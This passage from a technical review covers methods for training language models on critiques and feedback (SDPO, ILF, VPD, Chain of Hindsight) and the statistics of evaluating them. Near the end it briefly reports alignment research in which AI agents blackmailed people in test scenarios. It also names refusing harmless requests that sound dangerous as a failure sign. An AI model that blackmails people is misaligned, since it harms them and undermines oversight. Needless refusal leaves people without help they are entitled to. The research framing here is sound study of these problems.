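In the running example, the draft sorts the list and adds up the first three numbers, and the critique explains that the function has to leave out negatives and zero. These are made-up probabilities for some of the draft's tokens:

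| Token in the draft | Without the critique | With the critique | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lst` | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| `.sort` | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 |
| `()` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| `return` | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| `sum` | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| `[:3]` | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

`.sort` gets most of the penalty, because the teacher assigns a higher probability to continuing the line as `lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]`. `return` gets some, since a filter could still go between the sort and the sum. The slice `[:3]` is correct and gets no penalty. GRPO would give all six tokens the same penalty for the failed test.

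The loss covers every possible next token, so it also shows the student what to write instead. Suppose that after `lst` the student gives "=" a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.75, and that both leave 0.15 for everything else. The KL divergence at that position is

$$0.80 \ln\frac{0.80}{0.10} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.75} + 0.15 \ln\frac{0.15}{0.15} = 1.53$$

and training shifts probability from `.sort` to "=".

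Fine-tuning on the refined program makes the same correction at that point, because the draft and the refinement are identical up to `lst`. After that, the two methods train on different text. The refinement never contains an unfiltered sort, so fine-tuning on it can't teach the model what to do after making that mistake, whereas SDPO can teach it to add the filter late. But fine-tuning trains the model on the whole filter line, while SDPO teaches only the "=" of that line from this draft, and the rest once a later draft starts that way.

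Hübotter and colleagues give a real example from Qwen3-8B. The task is to return all numbers from 1 to n, the draft returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions differ from the draft mainly where the range has to change and match it at most other tokens.

### SDPO on programming problems

The main experiment used 131 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests from running the programs. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher also saw that program. Training used a random half of the tests and validation used all of them, so the scores in the first column measure progress on the training problems more than transfer to new ones.

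| Training of Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench | Average on four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct programs | 42.7% | 41.4 |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4 |

The third row is close to ILF, and SDPO beat it by 6.1 points with half as many generated programs per step. SDPO also lost slightly less of the model's performance on other tasks. The fine-tuning data came from the initial teacher, while SDPO's teacher improves during training. But SDPO also peaked at 48.8% with a frozen teacher, so its advantage more likely comes from training on the model's own drafts. Scoring each token separately explains part of the advantage. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the scores over each draft, SDPO did worse, though still better than GRPO.

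These results are weaker evidence about critiques than they seem. In a shorter run, the student reached 39.9% when the teacher saw only test output, 42.6% when the teacher saw only a correct program, and 48.3% when the teacher saw both. The test output clearly helped, but a correct program, which is a demonstration rather than a critique, was more useful on its own. Adding the draft to the teacher's prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to repeat the draft.

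SDPO can also learn from feedback before any attempt has succeeded. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one problem at a time, using nine problems that it originally solved in fewer than 3% of batches of 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in context. On most of these problems, the initial teacher never wrote a correct program, so ILF would have had no refinement to train on.

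The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and Qwen2.5 1.5B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

### A critique or the right answer?

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher that can see a correct solution still needs a critique, using logic puzzles and mathematics. They had one model mark the errors in failed attempts and two others confirm them, then checked whether the teacher's scores dropped at those errors. The table gives the change in the log-probability of the student's tokens just after the first error, measured in standard deviations of the same quantity in correct parts of the attempt. A negative number means that the teacher penalizes the error.

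| What the teacher sees (Qwen3-1.7B) | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | +0.11 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| Critique by the model itself | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

When shown the reference solution, the teacher barely reacted to the errors and sometimes favoured them. Maniparambil and colleagues explain that finding an error requires comparing the attempt with the solution step by step, and a model that only assigns probabilities to existing text cannot write out that comparison. A critic can, and its critique gives the teacher the result.

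This is some of the best evidence that a critique can add something beyond the corrected output, but the effect depends on the critic. All the critics saw the reference solution, but GPT-5.2 is far more capable than Qwen3-1.7B and could contribute its own analysis. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the critiques, the effect nearly vanished, and on the easier mathematics it was no larger than with the reference solution. The larger Olmo 3 32B did better with its own critiques than with the reference solution in mathematics (−0.39 and −0.42, against −0.09 and −0.06), but not on the puzzles.

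Maniparambil and colleagues also split GPT-5.2's critiques into the quoted error and the reason it was wrong. On the puzzles, the full critique scored −0.62, the reason alone −0.47 and the quote alone −0.16. The quote mostly affected where the teacher reacted, while the reason lowered the probability of the wrong step. With a full critique, the teacher was much more likely to follow an error with a word such as "Wait" or "But". A student trained this way may therefore learn to correct errors midway as well as avoid them.

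In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems and tested it on 30 others, with 12 attempts at each. Average accuracy peaked at 19.7% with GRPO, 30.6% when the teacher saw a reference solution, and 35.8% when it saw step-by-step feedback from the larger QwQ-32B. The 5-point gap between the last two is equivalent to fewer than two problems, and Kara and Ersoy used the same test problems to pick each method's best checkpoint.

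Their "critique" is also close to a refinement. The critic copies the student's correct steps word for word and rewrites the wrong ones. When it wrote only that a step was correct, the teacher gave the student's wording of that step a lower probability, because the wording was no longer in its prompt. A reference solution causes the same problem throughout, because it words even the steps it shares with the student's solution differently. The result therefore supports using feedback that stays close to the draft, which could be a minimal repair like those in ILF's code dataset.

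*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines rewriting with token scores. The student sees the critique and rewrites its answer from the last error onwards, and the teacher scores only the rewritten part. This avoids scoring text that follows a mistake, where the teacher's predictions are less reliable.

The critic can also be weaker than the model it helps. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini criticised answers by the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. On IFEval, the share of prompts with at least one correct answer in 16 rose from 77.8% with independent attempts to 90.8% with critiques and revision. The share was still 88.0% when the researchers chose critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find one, so most of the gain probably came from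 revision itself. Good critiques mattered more on the science questions in GPQA. There, the share rose from 83.8% to 90.4% with critiques and revision, but was only 83.3% with the harmful critiques.

Jin and colleagues therefore filter the critiques before using them to train the stronger model. They keep a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. They present the method as a way to supervise models on tasks too hard for the supervisor, but the filter requires the correct answer, which would often be unavailable on such tasks.

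### When the teacher stops helping

As the student learns what the teacher knows, the feedback changes the predictions less and the student has less to learn from. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* that SDPO hits this limit because no part of its loss trains the teacher to use feedback. Hübotter and colleagues' teacher shares the student's weights, with some smoothing, and became more accurate during training, so Li, Nijkamp and colleagues are only partly right to call it fixed. However, its ability to use feedback improves only as a side effect.

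Variational policy distillation (VPD) alternates between training the teacher and training the student, in another version of the EM algorithm that Scheurer and colleagues used to interpret ILF. In the E-step, the teacher learns to tell successful drafts from failed ones by reading the feedback. Each draft gets a score based on how much more likely the feedback makes it:

$$r = \beta \log \frac{q(x_0 \mid c, f)}{\pi(x_0 \mid c)}$$

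Here $q$ is the teacher, $\pi$ is the student, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss is $-\log \sigma(r - \delta)$ for a correct draft and $-\log \sigma(\delta - r)$ for a failed one, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\delta$ is a running average of the scores. A failed draft adds 1.31 to the loss if it scores 1 above $\delta$ and 0.31 if it scores 1 below, so the teacher learns to give failed drafts lower probability. In the M-step, the student learns from the teacher with the SDPO loss. The teacher and student still share one set of weights. Li and colleagues run one E-step for every five M-steps.

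During training on LiveCodeBench, the gap between the teacher's scores for correct and incorrect drafts shrank with SDPO and grew with VPD. A shrinking gap is weak evidence of a problem, since it would also shrink if the student had learned all it could from the teacher. It is more worrying that SDPO's accuracy on some science tasks fell late in training, while VPD's did not.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench, test output as feedback | Science questions, model's own critiques |
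|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 47.3% | 74.9% |
| VPD | 49.6% | 78.1% |

The 2.3-point gain on LiveCodeBench is three of the 131 problems. SDPO's lead over GRPO was 1.7 points in this paper, down from 7.6 in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, mostly because GRPO scored 45.6% here and 41.2% there. The science result is more convincing, because VPD also beat SDPO on all four subjects with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The extra step made training 30% to 55% slower.

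Neither method worked well in every setting. On competition mathematics, SDPO's accuracy collapsed during training. VPD delayed the collapse, but GRPO still did best. The same happened with a base model that could not use the feedback because it had not learned to follow instructions. Li and colleagues suggest that imprecise feedback does more harm in mathematics, where one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Song and colleagues' method may have avoided this because it checks each second attempt against a reward, while the SDPO loss trains the model to match the teacher even when the teacher is wrong.

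### Asking the model for praise

A feedback-conditioned policy also reads feedback and writes an answer, but it learns to write the answer that the feedback was about. In the running example, it would learn to produce the faulty draft from the prompt and the complaint about negative numbers. After training, the developer puts praise in the prompt, and the model should write an answer that deserves it.

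Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) tested an early version, Chain of Hindsight, on summaries and dialogue in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*. They used human ratings to put labels such as "Bad:" before one answer and "Good:" before a better one, masked the labels from the loss, and prompted the trained model with "Good". To discourage the model from copying the first answer into the second, they hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens. Human judges preferred Chain of Hindsight's summaries to an RLHF model's in 45.3% of comparisons, preferred the RLHF model's in 30.8%, and rated the rest as ties. People supplied the ratings, but the feedback text came from templates, so the experiment did not test written critiques.

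Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, used free-form critiques by GPT-5 nano. Their model learns to maximise $\log \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid c, f)$ over its own drafts, good and bad. By Bayes' rule, the ideal result is

$$\pi(x_0 \mid c, f) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\; p(f \mid c, x_0)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p$ describes the critic. Suppose the original model writes the faulty function 80% of the time and the correct one 20% of the time, and the critic praises them 10% and 90% of the time. Asking for praise then gives the correct function with a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

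The trained model responded to the feedback in its prompt, scoring 68.5% on MATH500 when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. But this first stage raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over five mathematics benchmarks only from 27.0% to 28.8%, while fine-tuning on correct answers raised it to 30.4%. In a second stage, the model wrote new answers to prompts containing praise, received new critiques and trained on those. This raised its average to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%.

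Luo and colleagues describe the method as free of verifiers and data filtering, but they built the first dataset by choosing one correct and one incorrect answer per problem. They also used numerical scores to decide which critiques counted as praise. When the praise included remarks about conciseness, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable.

Critique fine-tuning (CFT) on the same short critiques reduced the average to 9.1%, which suggests that CFT needs the detailed analysis in GPT-4o's critiques. A feedback-conditioned policy can use vaguer comments, since it only has to learn which answers receive them. Unlike a teacher in self-distillation, however, it does not use a critique to work out how a bad answer should change. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a model that still reads feedback after training may follow a wrong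 critique.

### Learning from users' replies

All the feedback in the experiments above came from models or from running programs, except for the ratings in Chain of Hindsight. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applies SDPO to replies people wrote in real chatbot conversations. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." The teacher, which has that reply in its prompt, gives a lower probability to the unwanted words after "YES".

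One training run for Qwen3-8B used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a collection selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for changes. A second run used 14,000 random conversations from WildChat, the larger collection from which WildFeedback was drawn.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
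| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on conversations that contain feedback produced small gains on all five tests. Training on random conversations neither helped nor hurt much. Many replies change the subject, and in the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, such replies barely changed the teacher's predictions. For instance, a request to multiply 27 by 4 had almost no effect on the scores of the preceding email.

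The experiment also puts SDPO at a disadvantage, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the original answers, so Qwen learned from complaints about mistakes it might never have made. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, while SDPO raised it to 46.1, so simple imitation of the old answers can't explain the gain. The experiment does not compare SDPO with ILF. That comparison would require Qwen to write a new answer after reading each reply and then train on the new answer.

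Training on a user's replies can also adapt a model to that person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, Qwen3-4B's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model's style changed to match. Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries, so real people might be harder to satisfy. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of training to shopping assistants, using a teacher that reads customers' comments and scores the assistant's original response.

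Replies from the public are riskier to train on than critiques from hired annotators, because SDPO cannot distinguish a user who keeps pushing for an unsafe answer from one with a fair complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles, in effect a small constitution, to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets replies, but they have not tested this.

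## Repeating the cycle and checking what was learned

Critiques go out of date as a model changes. A model that has learned to add missing facts to its summaries may start adding too many, and the earlier critiques would not cover that. Scheurer and colleagues therefore designed ILF to run in rounds, with people criticising the newly trained model's drafts each time. Chen and colleagues suggest running another round whenever new bugs turn up or Python's syntax changes.

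### Three rounds of 100 critiques

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Scheurer and colleagues report trying up to three rounds of training with 100 refinements each. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the first 100 and had it summarise 100 more posts. People criticised these summaries, the usual steps produced new refinements, and the researchers continued training the model on those. The third round worked the same way. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of first-round refinements, which correct InstructGPT's drafts.

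Judges compared the two models' summaries directly, so a 50% win rate means no difference. Each win rate has a standard error of 1.9 points. "Afresh" means that training started again from the original GPT-3.

| Multi-round model | Model trained on first-round data only | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, continued | 200 refinements, continued | 53.2% |
| Two rounds, continued | 200 refinements, afresh | 49.4% |
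| Three rounds, continued | 300 refinements, afresh | 50.9% |
| Two rounds pooled, afresh | 200 refinements, afresh | 48.9% |
| Three rounds pooled, afresh | 300 refinements, afresh | 55.6% |

Only the last result is more than two standard errors from 50%. Scheurer and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erases what a model learned from older data. Training afresh on two or three rounds of data at once would avoid this, but the model trained afresh on two rounds scored 48.9%. The researchers say they can't explain this result.

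The evidence for forgetting is weak because it rests on the gap between 55.6% and 50.9%, which is about 1.7 standard errors if the two win rates are independent. The training settings also differed. The researchers tuned them for 200 and 300 examples when training afresh, but reused the settings for 100 examples when they continued training the two-round model. Weaker drafts could also help explain why the second round added so little, since GPT-3 still scored slightly below InstructGPT after training on 100 refinements.

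Later work does make forgetting plausible. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on three skills in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined quickly once training moved to the next. Successive rounds of ILF train on the same task, though, so each round should cause less forgetting.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found a similar problem within one model's training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on Claude's answers to make it behave better as an agent, which lowered its score on GPQA's science questions. Training it afterwards on its own answers to ordinary requests restored the score but eroded the new behaviour. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start preserved most of the score and most of the new behaviour. This supports pooling the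 data from the rounds of ILF, even if forgetting does not explain the 2023 results.

A direct test for forgetting would measure whether the model's loss on first-round refinements rises after each later round. The pooled model should also write the drafts for the next round. In the 2023 experiment, the continued models wrote those drafts, so nobody criticised the pooled model's mistakes.

### A fair comparison

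Even a clear gain from more rounds would not show that the critiques caused it. To find out, a developer could train six copies of one model, using the same prompts and drafts.

| Training target | Compare with | What a gain would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | the untrained model | practice with the task and format helps |
| Refinements made without a critique | drafts | a second attempt helps |
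| Refinements made with a shuffled critique | refinements made without one | critiques help even if they concern another draft |
| Refinements made with the right critique | refinements made with a shuffled one | the content of the critique helps |
| The right critique plus the refinement | the same refinement alone | the critique is a useful training target |
| The right critique alone | drafts | learning to criticise improves answers |

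A developer deciding whether to pay for critiques should also compare refinements made with the matching critique to refinements made with no critique. Better results than with shuffled critiques are not enough to justify the expense, because a shuffled critique can mislead the refinement model.

All six models should answer from the prompt alone at test time. The model trained on both texts can learn each from separate examples, which avoids the extra editing step that made the GPT-3 test of this format hard to interpret.

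The developer should also select all refinements by the same rule, and a selector that is given the critique would favour the models with relevant critiques. Unit tests create a different problem, because each refinement method repairs programs for a different set of tasks. The developer could first train only on tasks that every method solved, to compare the quality of the programs. They could then train on all of each method's repairs, to include the benefit of solving more tasks.

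Knowing that a draft is wrong is useful even without a critique. Zhang and colleagues took problems that a model had failed four times and gave it one of three kinds of feedback: a statement that its answer was wrong, the same statement with the correct final answer, or a step-by-step critique. Each kind led to some correct refinements. In the code study, every criticised draft had failed its tests, so the refinement prompt without a critique should at least include that fact.

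Matching the number of training tokens is harder. With 20-token critiques and 40-token refinements, 5,000 pairs contain 300,000 target tokens, while the refinements alone contain 200,000. Adding 2,500 refinements would equalize the totals but also show the model more posts. Repeating examples instead could cause overfitting, which Scheurer and colleagues observed when they trained for more than one pass through the data. A better control would keep every refinement and add a critique of a different draft as a second target, so that only the relevance of the critique changes.

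An experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy shows why such a control matters. They trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When the training answers also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set also raised the rate, to 62.5%, for reasons the researchers can't explain. Without that control, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the stated rule.

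### What 698 summaries can detect

With 698 test summaries, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 698}$, or 1.9 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a gap between two independent scores:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2} = \sqrt{1.9^2 + 1.9^2} = 2.7$$

A gap between two win rates is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 5.3 points here. When judges compare two models directly, as in the multi-round tests, the single win rate must differ from 50% by more than 3.7 points. The ratios below use the standard errors that Scheurer and colleagues report for each result.

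| Published gap | Points | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| ILF over training on critiques and refinements | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| ILF over InstructGPT | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Three pooled rounds over first-round data | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| ILF over InstructGPT, both with best-of-64 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| ILF over training on drafts | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Second round over more first-round data, continued | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| ILF over training on human summaries, first evaluation | 2.4 | 1.0 |

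The first four gaps are distinguishable from noise, though the fourth only just. The last three are not.

If a true effect is only just large enough to reach significance, an experiment will miss it about half the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the effect must be 2.8 standard errors. If critiques add 2 points to the final model's win rate, detecting that would take about 7,900 test posts at the noise level of the first evaluation. Miller recommends calculating the difference between models on each test item before averaging, which would reduce the number of posts needed if the models do well or badly on the same posts.

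The standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations understate standard errors by 40 to 60%. If that applied here, even the 55.6% for three pooled rounds would be within two standard errors of 50%. The same paper includes a null test, which compares two samples from one model to measure how much they differ by chance.

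The 2023 project evaluated the same ILF summaries twice, and they scored 4.7 points higher the second time. The posts were also the same, so the difference must come from the judges or from the other summaries in the ranking. A fair comparison of all six models should therefore include them in a single evaluation.

### What 100 programming tasks can detect

For programs, Chen and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of 100 test tasks. Miller's formula for the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time is:

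$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $K$ is the number of programs per task. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gap between the models varies from task to task, and each $\sigma^2$ measures how much one model's results vary on the same task.

Miller gives an example where pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. Each $\sigma^2$ is then 1/6, and $\omega^2$ is 1/12. (Miller gives 1/9, which doesn't match the covariance of 1/24 in the same example.) With 100 tasks and 30 programs per task, the standard error is 3.1 points. An observed gap has to exceed 6.0 points to be significant, and a true gap has to be 8.6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

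By this estimate, ILF's 10-point lead over the untrained model and 14-point lead over training on reference solutions are real, but its 3-point lead over training on human repairs could be noise. Detecting a true 3-point gap would take about 820 tasks. Sampling more programs would barely help, because most of the remaining noise comes from the choice of tasks.

Scores may be more closely correlated across tasks when models are fine-tuned from the same starting point. With a correlation of 0.8, the threshold for significance drops to 4.1 points, still above ILF's lead over human repairs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found even larger benefits from task-by-task comparison on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming tasks. Combining this comparison with averaging over many samples reduced the gap needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. However, Bowyer,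 Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formulas understate uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, so a borderline result on 100 tasks deserves some suspicion.

These calculations also leave out random variation in training. With only 78 training programs, a different random choice of repairs could change the model noticeably. Each of the six models should be trained several times, ideally with newly sampled refinements. Six models also allow 15 pairwise comparisons, so some gaps may look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can correct for this, but choosing one or two main comparisons before seeing the results would help more.

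### Signs of failure

If a model's scores rise as its outputs become longer, judges may be rewarding length, especially since selection can favour longer refinements. Shorter outputs can also be a warning sign. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical answers without any reasoning, its average output shrank from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Brief refinements could harm a reasoning model in the same way.

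Training on critiques about harm can make a model evasive. A good check is to count how often it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for help killing a frozen computer program. People, not a preference model, should judge the model's answers.

Leftover phrases are easier to find. In Shenfeld and colleagues' work, the student model sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because its teacher had been given one. Excluding the first few tokens from the loss mostly solved this without reducing accuracy. A model trained on refinements might similarly write "The corrected version now includes..." to a user who never saw a draft. Masking the opening would miss such a phrase later in the answer, so the developer should also search the refinements for these phrases before training.

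The gains may also be limited to the kinds of fault critics mentioned. Most critiques in the 2023 summarisation data concerned missing information. A model could learn to include more facts while getting more of them wrong, and still win more comparisons. Judges should therefore score coverage and accuracy separately. An unrelated test such as GPQA can show whether training has damaged other abilities.

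### Faults nobody criticised

An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that corrections can affect behaviour far from the training data. The training data was advice about ethical dilemmas, and none of the rewrites corrected an AI agent's actions. Training on the rewritten answers still nearly eliminated misbehaviour by an agent, while training on the first answers barely helped. However, the rewrites followed a constitution that covers honesty and human oversight in general, so the model was applying familiar principles to a new situation.

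Narrower training generalised less well. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios close to the tests, misbehaviour on those tests fell, but a separate automated audit found no improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it does show the danger of testing a model only on the faults its training data targeted.

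Explanations may help corrections generalise. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice that took animal welfare into account. In one version of the data, they kept the practical recommendations but replaced the reasons about animals with ordinary practical ones. The model trained on this version showed less concern for animals on new prompts than models trained with the original reasons. Kutasov and colleagues did not test the effect of changing only the reasons, and this experiment comes close to doing so. But the judge scored how much concern the answers expressed, which favours a model that has learned to talk about animals.

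A model could also learn different lessons from the same correction. In an experiment by Anthropic, models trained on identical conversations about cheese preferences later expressed different values about subjects such as art and transport, because each had first been trained on documents that explained the preferences in terms of a different value. A refinement without its critique may be similarly ambiguous, since it contains the change but often not the reason. Background documents do not always have such broad effects. In the tests by OpenAI, they made a difference only in cases close to the training data.

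Some evidence also comes from feedback used without training. *Verb-ICL* (2026) puts GPT-4.1's comments on past errors into a model's prompt. Only a few of the comments corrected the error they were about, but in 10 of 12 settings, using all the comments worked better than using only those few. The comments seem to contain advice that applies to other examples, although the larger set also made the prompt longer, which may have helped.

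None of these experiments tests whether one kind of fault becomes rarer even when critiques of it are withheld. The code data would suit such a test, because Chen and colleagues found that 36% of a sample of 50 human critiques addressed formatting and 30% addressed logic. A developer could train two models on refinements of the same formatting faults, one on refinements made with critiques and the other on refinements made without them, then count the logic errors in each model's new programs.
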